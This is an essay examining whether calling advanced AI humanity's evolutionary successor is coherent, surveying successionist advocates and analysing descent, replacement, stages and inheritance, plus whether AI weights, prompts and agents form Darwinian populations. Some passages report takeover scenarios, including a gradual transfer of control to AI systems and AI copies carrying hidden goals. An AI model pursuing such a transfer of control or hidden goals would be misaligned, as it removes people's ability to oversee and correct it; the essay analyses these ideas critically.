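# Is it coherent to call advanced AI humanity's evolutionary successor?

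## The claim that AI is humanity's evolutionary successor

Successionism is the view that artificial intelligence will replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, and that this is good or at least something to welcome. Its proponents often use biological language, calling AI the next step in evolution, our offspring, or our heir. The view has had defenders since the 1980s. By 2026 they included a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and some staff at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Whether the biological language makes sense is a separate question from whether the forecast is right.

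### From Mind Children to the Worthy Successor symposium

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early book-length version of the claim in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to match human intelligence within forty years, on personal computers costing ten thousand dollars, as he recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998). His evolutionary argument concerns inheritance. He argued that humans pass on not only genes but also knowledge, through speech, libraries and computers, and that machines do a larger share of the work of maintaining that knowledge every year. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves without help, Moravec wrote, "the new genetic takeover will be complete". He took the phrase from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first living things stored their hereditary information in clay crystals and that DNA later took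 over. After the new takeover, culture would pass from one generation of machines to the next without human bodies. Leithauser, reviewing the book in *No Loyalty to DNA*, read it as a proposal to redraw the tree of life with its deepest division between organic and inorganic life.

On 28 April 2026, Elon Musk testified about a private argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the jury Page had called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over digital life-forms, and that OpenAI existed because of that insult. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that Musk also testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be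 fine so long as AI survived.

Both versions come from Musk, who gave them in a case about why OpenAI was founded, and neither report includes a reply from Page. The physicist Max Tegmark, who also witnessed the quarrel, described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* and treated Page as a leading "digital utopian". Digital utopians believe that artificial life is "a natural and desirable next step in evolution", in the wording of Life Club's *Life 3.0 Summary and Review*. The disagreement is therefore well attested, but the remark about extinction rests on Musk's word.

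Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial, error and reward), made this case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*. He thinks succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable because nobody governs the whole world and the most intelligent beings tend to gain power. He encourages people to feel good about it. He says plants, animals and humans are all replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. He says AI opens an "age of design", in which intelligent things understand how intelligence works and can therefore change it faster and in new ways. Sutton ranks this among the great stages of the universe, after the appearance of stars, planets and life.

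Two of Sutton's claims are hard to reconcile with the slogan "next step in evolution". He says that future AIs may not replicate, because AIs will design other AIs. Natural selection works only on things that reproduce, so on his account AI looks more like the end of natural selection's leading role than its latest product. He also says that humans can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. Biological descent doesn't depend on such a choice, since wolves are the ancestors of dogs however we regard them. Sutton is milder than some others who hold the view. He allows that some forms of succession would be bad, and he wants any change to be voluntary.

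By the mid-2020s the view had a movement and a meeting place, which the journalist Sigal Samuel described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, in 2022. He holds that the universe tends toward more intelligent systems, and he urges people to help this process along by building advanced AI as fast as possible. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints".

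The meeting was an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so valuable that humanity should willingly hand the future to it. He bases this argument on the value of consciousness. Samuel found that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree. Afterwards, a researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AIs trained on human text.

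It's hard to say how common these views are. Guests at an event for successionists aren't a representative sample, and Samuel could name only the keynote speakers. The writer Jasmine Sun has spent time among AI builders in Silicon Valley, and *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* mentions only "a few" who hope for a machine future. Press coverage also blurs hope with acceptance. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* drew on a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price about people Price calls the "cheerful apocalyptics". Despite the headline, Landymore writes in the article that some of them are "pretty okay with" the end of humanity.

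### Three claims in one phrase

Samuel defines AI successionists as people who think that AI is "our rightful heir — the next step in cosmic evolution", and who would therefore hand the world over to it even if that meant human extinction. This definition combines a forecast (AI will displace humans), a classification (the displacement is a step in evolution) and a value judgement (it is good). People who use the phrase "evolutionary successor" tend to assert all three, but each could be true while the others are false.

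Displacement can happen without evolution. Cars displaced horses from city streets, but biologists don't consider cars a later stage of the horse. Natural selection also doesn't always produce something good. In late 2021, it led the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to displace the Delta variant because Omicron spread better, but that was not a reason to welcome it. And a person can welcome AI as a successor, as Faggella does, for reasons that don't depend on biology.

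Musk's remarks about bootloaders show that someone can keep the same forecast about AI while reversing their judgement of it. A bootloader is the small program that runs when a computer starts up and loads the main system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts that on 3 August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for something else. In the Spanish translation in Alvy's *Superinteligencias futuras* (2015), that something is digital superintelligence, and Musk adds that this looks increasingly probable. On 5 October 2026 he used the same image approvingly, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented the post as a recasting of his old warning.

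Many readers took the post as an endorsement of human replacement. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) collected several reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying, and Dean Ball of OpenAI understood Musk to mean that people are building a "successor species", which is Ball's phrase. In the post, Musk describes what would count as success for a bootloader but doesn't say what happens to the humans afterwards.

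In his interviews that autumn, Musk accepted the forecast and part of the value judgement, but he did not want humans gone. In October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could not expect to stay in control of machines far more intelligent than themselves, according to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In a podcast of 1 December, which the same site translated in another *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he predicted that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. But he said humanity should remain as a safety net, because humans have shown that they can survive on Earth and nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are. The future he likes best is the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where vastly superior AIs look after humans.

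### Replacing humans or turning them into something else

The philosopher Émile Torres, a sharp critic of these ideas, objects to the word "successionism" itself. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the word covers only the first of two ways in which people in Silicon Valley imagine the end of the human species. In the first, engineers build autonomous AIs from scratch, and these displace humans as an invasive species displaces the native species of an island. In the second, humans themselves become posthuman by enhancing their bodies, merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. People who want to be transformed often object strongly to being replaced. A journalist who writes only about AI successionists may therefore give the impression that everyone else in the industry wants *Homo sapiens* to survive.

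The distinction is real, but older writing blurred it. Moravec's book describes intelligent machines taking over from human biology, but it also describes people moving their minds into machines, where, in the words of the reviewer Rasmus, "our transplanted intelligence will be free to evolve and reinvent itself". Samuel's report records the difference. Some guests in New York were transhumanists, who want technology to improve the species, and others were posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist at her table hoped to merge humans with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution and ours.

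Torres also makes a weaker claim. Some people want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans (Torres calls this the "coexistence view"), and others want posthumans to replace us (the "replacement view"). Torres argues that coexistence would lead to replacement, because ordinary humans would be useless to their superiors and would use up resources. That may be a good prediction, but it doesn't show that people who favour coexistence want this outcome. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Calling such people "pro-extinctionists" presents the result Torres expects as their aim.

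Torres's point about ancestry is the useful part of the objection for the evolutionary question. Torres writes that in the transformation scenario our own evolutionary lineage changes radically, while in the displacement scenario the newcomers have no evolutionary relation to us beyond the fact that we made them. Judging this claim requires knowing what a lineage is.

### What biologists mean by evolution

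In biology, evolution is change in a population's inherited traits over generations. Natural selection is one of its causes, and the one that explains why organisms suit their surroundings. Tegmark gives a simple example in Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*. Some bacteria swim toward sugar, though no individual bacterium learned to do it. Random DNA mutations made some of their ancestors a little better at finding or using sugar. Those ancestors left more descendants, so the ability spread over many generations.

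This works only if there is heredity, the tendency of offspring to resemble their parents. A finch with a deep beak tends to have chicks with deep beaks. If deep-beaked finches survive a drought more often because they can crack hard seeds, the next generation will have deeper beaks on average. If beak depth depended only on what each chick ate, the same drought could kill the same birds without changing the beaks of later generations.

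Fitness is an organism's expected success at leaving descendants in a given environment. The everyday meaning of the word is misleading because it suggests strength or merit. In the sooty woods of industrial England, dark peppered moths had higher fitness than pale ones because birds overlooked them on blackened bark. When the air became cleaner, pale moths had the higher fitness, although neither kind had become better in any general sense.

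A lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants joined by reproduction or copying. Dogs belong to an unbroken lineage that runs back through ancient wolves. Replacing a group does not make the newcomer part of its lineage. Grey squirrels, which came from North America, have replaced red squirrels in most of England but are not descended from them.

Evolution also has no goal. A trait spreads because it helps its bearers leave descendants in present conditions. Mexican cave fish, for example, descend from fish with working eyes and lost their eyes over many generations in the dark. Biologists can explain this loss without calling it a move forward or backward. High intelligence has no special standing either. It evolved in a few lineages, while bacteria went on thriving without brains. The history of life looks much more like a branching bush than the staircase that talk of a "next step"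 suggests.

### How an AI model comes to exist

Comparisons between AI and living things depend on what gets copied and who decides, so it matters how engineers make a model. Most current AI models are neural networks. A network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Engineers write the program and choose the size of the network, but training sets the weights, which start out random. For a language model, the training software has the network guess the next word (or piece of a word) in a passage, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. In later rounds, people or other programs score the model's answers, and the software adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

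Training therefore changes one network many times. It does not usually involve a population of networks that reproduce, and in that respect it is more like learning within a single lifetime than like the example of the bacteria and their sugar.

The finished weights are a computer file that can be copied easily and exactly, so a company can run thousands of identical copies at once. The weights usually stay fixed while the model is in use, so the copies learn nothing lasting from the people they talk to. In Patel's interview, Sutton regards this as the central failing of language models. He expects future AIs to learn continually and to face a choice no animal has had. An AI with spare computing power could enlarge itself, or it could send a copy to study something on the other side of the planet and then absorb what the copy had learned. He warns that the returning copy could bring back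 viruses or hidden goals.

Fine-tuning looks more like descent with small changes than anything else engineers do with AI models. It means taking a copy of a model's weights and training it further, often on narrower material such as legal documents. The original is unchanged, so the result is two related models with different abilities. If a developer has published the weights, anyone can do this without asking, and popular open models have thousands of variants made by outsiders.

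When a company makes a new version of a model, its developers sometimes continue training the old weights. For a major release, they often train a new network of a different size from random starting weights, so no weights pass from the old model to the new one. They still draw on the old training code, much of the data and their own experience, and in many cases they also train the new model on text that the older one wrote. Two models with consecutive version numbers can therefore be near copies of each other or share no weights at all.

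People make the decisions at each of these points. Managers consider rivals and customers when they choose which designs to pay for and which models to release or retire, and outside developers choose which open model to build on. If AIs came to design other AIs, as Sutton forecasts, people would no longer make those choices.

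## Descendant, replacement, next stage or heir: four meanings of successor

How engineers make AI models doesn't settle whether AI could succeed humanity, because "successor" has at least four meanings.

- A descendant comes from us by reproduction or copying, and so belongs to our lineage.
- A replacement takes over a position that we held. The position may be ecological (the land, food and energy a species uses) or social (the work people do and the decisions they make).
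- A next stage is a later step in a sequence of kinds of organisation, such as the step from single cells to bodies made of many cells.
- An heir has a rightful claim to what we leave.

Whether something is a descendant, a replacement or a next stage is a question of fact, though the facts may be hard to get. "Heir" is a normative word, because anyone who calls AI our heir is saying that it ought to have what was ours. A descendant or a replacement need not be an heir. For example, a disinherited son is still a descendant, and a squatter who moves into a dead owner's house has replaced the owner without inheriting the house.

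Calling AI our heir also implies that it has a right to inherit, which successionists don't need to claim, because an outcome can be good without anyone having a right to it. It might be good for a rich man's money to go to a hospital, but the hospital has no right to the money unless he or the law gives it one.

### Replacement without descent

An asteroid struck the Earth 66 million years ago, and birds were the only dinosaurs to survive the extinction that followed, as *Rates of Dinosaur Body Mass Evolution* notes. Mammals then spread into many of the ways of life that the other dinosaurs had left, but they are not descended from dinosaurs. The line that led to mammals separated from the line that led to reptiles and birds more than 300 million years ago, long before the first dinosaur. *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* (Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues,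 2025) describes clawed footprints in Australian sandstone about 355 million years old, probably made by an early relative of the reptiles. If this interpretation is right, the split happened at least 35 million years earlier than most biologists had thought.

Mammals already existed before the dinosaurs died out. *Patterns of mammalian jaw ecomorphological disparity during the Mesozoic/Cenozoic transition* lists swimmers, diggers, gliders and a badger-sized meat-eater among the mammals that lived alongside dinosaurs.

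One group can replace another without driving it extinct. Rosenzweig and McCord argued in *Incumbent replacement* (1991) that competition may not often cause the extinctions in such takeovers. In their view, old species die out for whatever reason, and the newer group is quicker to produce species that fill the gaps. In their example, turtles that could bend their necks and tuck in their heads replaced stiff-necked turtles four or five times, in different parts of the world, and each replacement took millions of years. In North America, much of it happened during and just after a mass extinction. Similarly, AI could replace humans after a pandemic or a war in which it played no part.

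Invasive species replace others more directly. Grey squirrels arrived in England while red squirrels still lived there, ate the same food and carried a virus that kills red squirrels.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals were much closer relatives of the people who replaced them. Their lineage split from ours 520,000 to 630,000 years ago, according to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026). Neanderthals lived from Spain to the Altai Mountains in Central Asia and died out about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans for several thousand years.

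The two groups also interbred. People outside sub-Saharan Africa today carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA on average. *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2024) traces most of it to a single long period of mixing, between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* reports that Neanderthals had earlier received some DNA from relatives of early modern humans, about 200,000 years ago. So descent is a matter of degree where lineages mix. Some individual Neanderthals have living descendants, although no Neanderthal population survives.

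Biologists still disagree about how the Neanderthals disappeared. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes how modern humans could have replaced them by absorbing them. In the model, small groups of modern humans keep arriving and interbreeding with Neanderthals, and almost all the Neanderthal DNA is gone within 10,000 to 30,000 years.

Evidence from Belgium and France counts against this account, at least for that region. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) reports DNA from 27 late Neanderthals at ten sites. It found no sign of recent interbreeding with modern humans, who had reached northwestern Europe by about 47,000 years ago. Harmful mutations had not built up over time, so a slow genetic decline doesn't explain the extinction well either. We can know that modern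 humans replaced Neanderthals without knowing why.

### Descent without replacement

A species can also disappear by turning into another one. Biologists use the word anagenesis for change within a single line that never branches. *Lokiceratops rangiformis gen. et sp. nov*, which describes a new horned dinosaur, questions many supposed examples but finds the case for *Triceratops* compelling, where an earlier species seems to have changed into a later one. If so, the later species did not outcompete the earlier one, and the lineage continued under a new name. Palaeontologists call this pseudo-extinction, and *Forty years later*, a review of the five largest mass extinctions, suggests that it is very common in the fossil record. It is the closest biological parallel to the future in which humans gradually turn themselves into posthumans.

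Dogs are descendants that coexist with their relatives, today's wolves. Dogs now far outnumber wolves, but they became so numerous by living with people, and wolves still hunt deer and elk where people let them.

Transmissible cancers are stranger descendants. An ordinary cancer is a line of cells that starts with one cell of the patient's body and dies when the patient does. In a transmissible cancer, living tumour cells pass into another animal and keep growing there. Scientists know of three in mammals: one in dogs and two in Tasmanian devils.

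The dog cancer, canine transmissible venereal tumour, spreads during mating. Baez-Ortega, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage*, worked out its history from 546 tumours collected in 43 countries. They compared the protein-coding part of each tumour's DNA with healthy DNA from the host dogs to identify the mutations that arose in the cancer. One kind of mutation builds up at a steady rate, about seven a year for every ten million places in the DNA where it can occur, so they could date the cancer by counting these mutations.

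By this clock, the cancer began in a single dog about 6,200 years ago, give or take about 2,000 years, probably in Central or Northern Asia. It reached the Americas around 500 years ago and had spread to dogs all over the world by about a century ago, probably because people took dogs on ships.

That first dog is long dead, but all the tumours still carry its genome, as Gori, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2025) explain in *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer*. They also found that one branch of the cancer, so far seen only in Nepal and India, contains a piece of another dog's DNA, about 15 million letters long, which it picked up from a host around 2,000 years ago.

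The cancer is a descendant of a dog in the full biological sense. It has not replaced dogs and could not live without them. *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* describes the cancer as generally non-fatal, with tumours that shrink after three to nine months. It's hard to see it as a next stage after the dog, since its ancestors were animals with brains and it is a parasite that multiplies by cell division. Baez-Ortega and colleagues suspect that, despite its worldwide spread, its fitness may be falling as harmful mutations pile up. Nobody would say it has a rightful claim to anything left behind by the dog it came from.

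In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey contrasts these cancers with tools and language. All began as products of living things, but the cancers became separate lineages that evolve by natural selection, while tools and language still depend on people to maintain them.

### What makes something a next stage

A sequence of stages needs a rule for ordering them. In the sequence Rainey describes, genes joined to form chromosomes, ancient microbes merged into complex cells, single cells gave rise to many-celled bodies, and some of those bodies formed societies like ant colonies. The rule is that each new kind of individual consists of things that once reproduced on their own. Biologists call these steps transitions in individuality. A later stage doesn't have to replace an earlier one; single-celled life, for example, is still widespread.

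The order in which groups became dominant is a poor way to define evolutionary stages. *The State of Squamate Genomics* notes that early relatives of mammals were diverse and abundant before the age of reptiles. Reptiles then replaced them. If each period of dominance were a stage, the mammal line would be the stage both before and after the reptiles.

Richard Sutton's great stages of the universe (stars, planets, life and then design) follow a different rule, based on how things come into being. They involve neither descent nor replacement, since stars don't produce planets by copying themselves and life hasn't replaced planets.

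### Three AI cases

A very capable AI that merely kept running after its makers died would not have succeeded them in any of the four senses. A solar-powered weather satellite could also keep sending readings after everyone who built it had died, but it would only be doing the job it always did.

An AI that governed surviving humans would replace them socially but not ecologically. They would still farm, eat and have children, but would no longer make the main decisions. *Instrumental succession* (Estep 2026) describes how this could happen without an AI that wants power. Companies, for their own reasons, protect their AI systems from attack, improve them and buy them more chips and energy. As the systems become more capable, people hand them more decisions, and control may gradually pass to them altogether. As an early sign, Estep cites Anthropic's report that by May 2026 its model Claude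 was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. This is evidence of delegation, but managers can take delegated work back, so it doesn't show that control has already passed to the AI.

The remaining case is AI that exists after human extinction. If it went on mining, building and making decisions where people once did, it would have replaced us, whatever had killed us. If a data centre only ran until its power failed, it would have outlasted us without replacing us, as a satellite might.

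None of these AIs would be our descendant by biological reproduction. A digital copy of a person's brain would more plausibly count as a descendant, and some people argue that AI trained on human writing descends from us through culture. The table doesn't rule out descent through culture.

| Case | Descendant? | Replacement? | Next stage? | Heir? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals after the dinosaurs | No | Yes, in many ecological positions | No | No |
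| Modern humans after Neanderthals | Partly, through interbreeding | Yes | No | Biology can't settle it |
| Later *Triceratops* after earlier *Triceratops* | Yes | No, there was no rival | No | No |
| Grey squirrels in England | No | Yes, in most of the country | No | No |
| Dogs and ancient wolves | Yes | No | No | No |
| Transmissible dog cancer | Yes | No, it lives on dogs | No | No |
| Many-celled bodies and single cells | Yes | No | Yes | No |
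| A tool that outlives its makers | No | No | No | No |
| AI that governs surviving humans | Not biologically | Socially, yes | Depends on the sequence | Depends on a value premise |
| AI after human extinction | Not biologically | Yes, if it does what humans did | Depends on the sequence | Depends on a value premise |

### What it takes for the claim to be coherent

The claim that AI is humanity's evolutionary successor is coherent if it has a definite meaning, keeps that meaning throughout the argument, and could turn out to be true or false. A claim can be coherent without being true, as with the claim that mammals descend from dinosaurs.

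The debate over horned dinosaurs shows how fossil evidence can test a claim of descent. *A new, transitional centrosaurine ceratopsid from the Upper Cretaceous Two Medicine Formation* proposes that several species formed a single unbranched line, and explains that fossils showing two of them lived at the same time would refute this. *Lokiceratops rangiformis gen. et sp. nov* objects that palaeontologists know many of these dinosaurs from only one specimen. Two species that lived side by side would then probably turn up in different layers by chance, and the older fossil would look like the ancestor of the younger one.

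People often say "AI is the next step in cosmic evolution" without saying what would count as a next step. If anything that comes after humans counts, then rats that took over cities after a nuclear war would count too, and no possible future could prove the claim wrong. A defender can fix this by saying which sequence they mean and what determines its order.

The claim that AI is our heir needs a different kind of condition, because observation alone couldn't establish it. Its defenders have to say what would give AI a right to what we leave. They might say, for example, that humans would have to hand over power freely. We could then ask whether that had happened and whether it would be enough.

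### How an argument changes the meaning of successor

Philosophers call it equivocation when an argument works only because a word changes meaning partway through. Here is a simple case:

1. AI will take over from humanity, so it will be humanity's successor.
2. A successor has a right to what its predecessor leaves.
3. Therefore AI has a right to what humanity leaves.

The first line uses "successor" to mean a replacement, and the second uses it to mean an heir. Both lines can sound reasonable, but the argument fails if the word keeps one meaning throughout. The same reasoning would give grey squirrels a right to England's woods because they have largely replaced red squirrels there. Adding the premise that whatever replaces us has a right to what we leave would make the argument valid, but the squirrel example makes that premise hard to believe.

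Calling AI our offspring can similarly lead people to assume that a descendant is also an heir. Parents usually want their children to inherit because they love them, and the law often gives children a claim as well. Descent alone creates neither the love nor the legal claim, as the dog cancer shows.

The meaning can also shift within the idea of replacement. Estep uses "succession" for a transfer of control, which would change our social position but not necessarily our ecological one. An argument that starts from this meaning and concludes that humans would die out needs a further reason to think that people without power would not survive.

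Critics of successionism can make the same kind of mistake if they reason that AI isn't part of our lineage, so it can't be our successor and we needn't worry that it will replace us. Torres's comparison with invasive species avoids this error, because an invasive species can drive out animals it isn't related to.

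## Whether AI systems can be units of selection

People who say that AI evolves rarely specify what evolves. It might be a file of weights, the code that trained it, or the company that owns both. Biologists have a similar problem, since genes, cells, organisms and groups all vary and multiply. They ask which of these is the unit of selection, the kind of entity whose variation, heredity and differing success drive an evolutionary change. The theory they use doesn't require DNA, so it can apply literally to AI.

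### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents who contribute a lot to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that the last condition is mistaken, because only the trait has to be heritable, not reproductive success. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproductive success after that. People who cite Lewontin's conditions today therefore usually mean variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success.

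These conditions nearly always produce change, but there are exceptions. In one of Godfrey-Smith's examples, individuals of medium height have the most offspring, but some of those offspring are short or tall, which cancels the effect of selection and leaves the population unchanged.

The conditions leave out several things people often associate with natural selection. Lewontin required no particular mechanism of inheritance and explicitly allowed for cultural inheritance. He didn't require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat will still evolve if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith added that variation need not be random, and that biologists have no theoretical reason to separate natural from artificial selection. So AI doesn't fail to meet the conditions merely because engineers deliberately change it and customers choose among the results.

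An evolving entity doesn't have to do its own copying. Lewontin described experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. The enzyme sometimes made mistakes, and variants that it copied faster took over the tube. The original RNA and one variant both doubled every minute, but when the experimenters added a chemical that slows copying, the original doubled every 4.1 minutes and the variant, which was resistant, every 2.0 minutes. The RNA couldn't multiply without the enzyme the experimenters supplied, much as a file of AI model weights can't multiply without a computer.

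### Replicators and interactors

The biologist Richard Dawkins thought the unit of selection had to last. An organism dies, and sexual reproduction breaks up its combination of genes, but a gene can survive for ages as a series of copies. He called such lasting units replicators and organisms their vehicles. The philosopher David Hull found "vehicle" too passive and proposed "interactor" instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as something that "interacts, as a cohesive whole, directly with its environment" so that some replicators get copied more than others. When a finch survives a drought because of its deep beak, the finch is the interactor and its genes are the replicators.

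AI has a similar division of labour. Weights on a disk do nothing until a computer runs them. The running system answers customers' questions, and if the customers like the answers, the company runs more copies of the weights. The weights are then the replicator and the running system is the interactor.

Something can evolve without being a replicator in Dawkins's sense, as Godfrey-Smith argued in 2007. A replicator has to pass on its structure faithfully, while natural selection needs only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation. This weaker requirement is relevant to AI because a new model may inherit something from an older one without being a close copy.

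### Meeting the conditions by degrees

Many things meet Lewontin's conditions, including some that will never evolve into anything interesting. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, therefore treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. He calls any collection that meets the conditions, more or less fully, a Darwinian population. In a set of reviews of the book, published under the same title with Godfrey-Smith's replies (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), the philosopher Kim Sterelny gives the cells of a worker ant as an example of a poor Darwinian population. The cells divide, mutate and pass on their mutations, but they have very little room to evolve.

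Godfrey-Smith compares populations along several dimensions, of which five matter most here:

- Fidelity of heredity is how closely offspring resemble their parents. If it is too low, copying errors destroy improvements faster than they can build up.
- Abundance of variation is how much the members differ. A population of identical members gives selection nothing to work on.
- Competition is how far one member's reproduction reduces the chances of the others.
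- Smoothness of the fitness landscape is easiest to picture as a map on which similar designs lie close together and height stands for fitness. On smooth ground a population can climb by small steps, but on jagged ground it gets stuck on a poor design.
- Dependence on intrinsic character is how far success comes from an individual's own features. Long legs may save a gazelle from a lion, but they won't save it from lightning. If luck decides most outcomes, the population changes at random.

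Godfrey-Smith defines reproduction just as loosely. It requires a new individual, one or more existing individuals that are mainly responsible for it, and a broad similarity of kind between them. The offspring can be an exact duplicate, and it needn't contain any of the parent's matter. HIV, for example, gets its genetic sequence into a human cell, and the cell builds new viruses from its own materials. He calls this formal reproduction, since the parent supplies only the form, and copying a computer file fits this description well.

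Godfrey-Smith also distinguishes "scaffolded" reproducers, such as viruses, which rely on another organism's machinery to reproduce. AI models would belong with them. He thinks this distinction matters, but the biologist David Queller, another reviewer in Dennett and colleagues, doubts that it does. Queller's example is cowbirds, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks, yet evolve as well as any other bird. His argument is convincing on whether scaffolded reproducers can evolve, but what they evolve into may still depend heavily on whoever runs the machinery, which for AI is mostly people.

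### Weights, prompts and agents

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI systems may meet them in the minimal sense, but place them far from the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution. Both sides write mostly about "AI systems" in general, but the answer differs from one part of a system to another.

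A set of weights is the most obvious candidate for a unit of selection. Exact copies don't vary, so a thousand copies of one model in a data centre can't evolve, however fast they multiply. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about most computer viruses, which spread without changing. Variation comes from fine-tuning, and each fine-tuned variant of an open model resembles its parent much more than it resembles unrelated models. People decide which models computers copy, and if developers build on the variants that work best, the population has variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success.

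This population has very high fidelity, and its fitness landscape is probably fairly smooth, since a small change to a model's weights usually makes a small change to its behaviour. The population scores lower on intrinsic character, because developers may choose a model for its maker's fame or its place at the top of a list rather than for its own properties. Developers can also average the weights of two variants, which gives the resulting model two parents.

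Natural selection is harder to find inside a single training run. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, compares the random starting weights to a pool of variation, from which training selects by strengthening whatever reduces the error. Erden adds that this happens only once, because nothing then adds new variation to the result. The comparison is also incomplete because weights don't reproduce, even when training makes them larger.

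Prompts change much faster than weights. A prompt is the text that tells a model what to do, and it may also give the model a persona, such as a patient maths tutor. People copy prompts that work, edit them and pass them on, and some engineers use programs to generate and test variants automatically. The wording is easier to inherit than the persona, because the same prompt can produce a patient tutor in one model and a tiresome one in another. A persona can also spread without anyone copying its prompt, if people see a conversation they like and try to recreate the persona in their own model. It may then be hard to tell which conversation was the parent. Godfrey-Smith gives a similar example, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes in his review. Someone plays a record turntable as a musical instrument and others take it up. Godfrey-Smith says that calling the first performance the parent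 of the others is close but "not quite accurate".

An agent is a model running with a prompt, a memory and tools such as a web browser. It is a very good interactor because it is the part of the system that acts directly on the world, but it is usually a poor reproducer. Agents can start other agents, which receive the same weights, some instructions and perhaps part of the first agent's memory. But these new agents normally shut down when the job is finished, whether they did it well or badly. They are like the cells of a worker ant, which die with the ant and can spread their genes only by helping the colony. An agent population would be more Darwinian if successful agents started more new agents than unsuccessful ones did and passed on what they had learned.

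### Training code, model families and companies

When companies train a new model from random weights, they reuse earlier training code with changes, so the code can have descendants even when the weights don't. Programmers copy code that produces good models, so the code acts as a replicator and the models it trains act as interactors. AI systems now write much of this code, so they are also part of the process that copies it.

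The fitness landscape for code is jagged because one wrong character can stop a program from running, so blind mutation would do badly. Programmers can jump between distant designs because they understand roughly what their changes will do. They also take ideas from rival companies' published papers. Boudry and Friederich argue that such borrowing tangles the lines of descent, and that the more borrowing and designed leaps there are, the less natural selection explains. But bacteria also swap genes across lineages and still evolve by natural selection, so borrowing alone doesn't rule it out.

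A model family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, is more like a lineage than an individual. A new version continues the family, just as a new calf continues a herd of buffalo. The family would reproduce only by splitting into two series that develop separately, as can happen when outsiders build their own series on an open model. There are also few families compared with the billions of bacteria in a flask, so accidents of funding or timing can easily outweigh differences in quality.

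Companies have the same problem. They vary in their methods and goals, and they occasionally have something like offspring, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and brought their skills and habits with them. But a successful company usually grows instead of reproducing. Boudry and Friederich count empires and human societies as marginal cases of natural selection for the same reason.

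| Candidate | What varies | What offspring inherit | What counts as reproduction | Who does the copying | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | The numbers, after fine-tuning | Most of the parent's numbers | Copying the file and training the copy further | Developers, using computers | Well, for open models with many variants |
| Model family | Size, design and abilities | Some mix of weights, code, data and know-how | One series splitting into two | Companies and outside developers | Poorly, with few families and rare splits |
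| Prompt or persona | Wording and character | The text, and the character less reliably | Copying, editing or imitating | Users, developers and some programs | Well for prompts, less well for personas |
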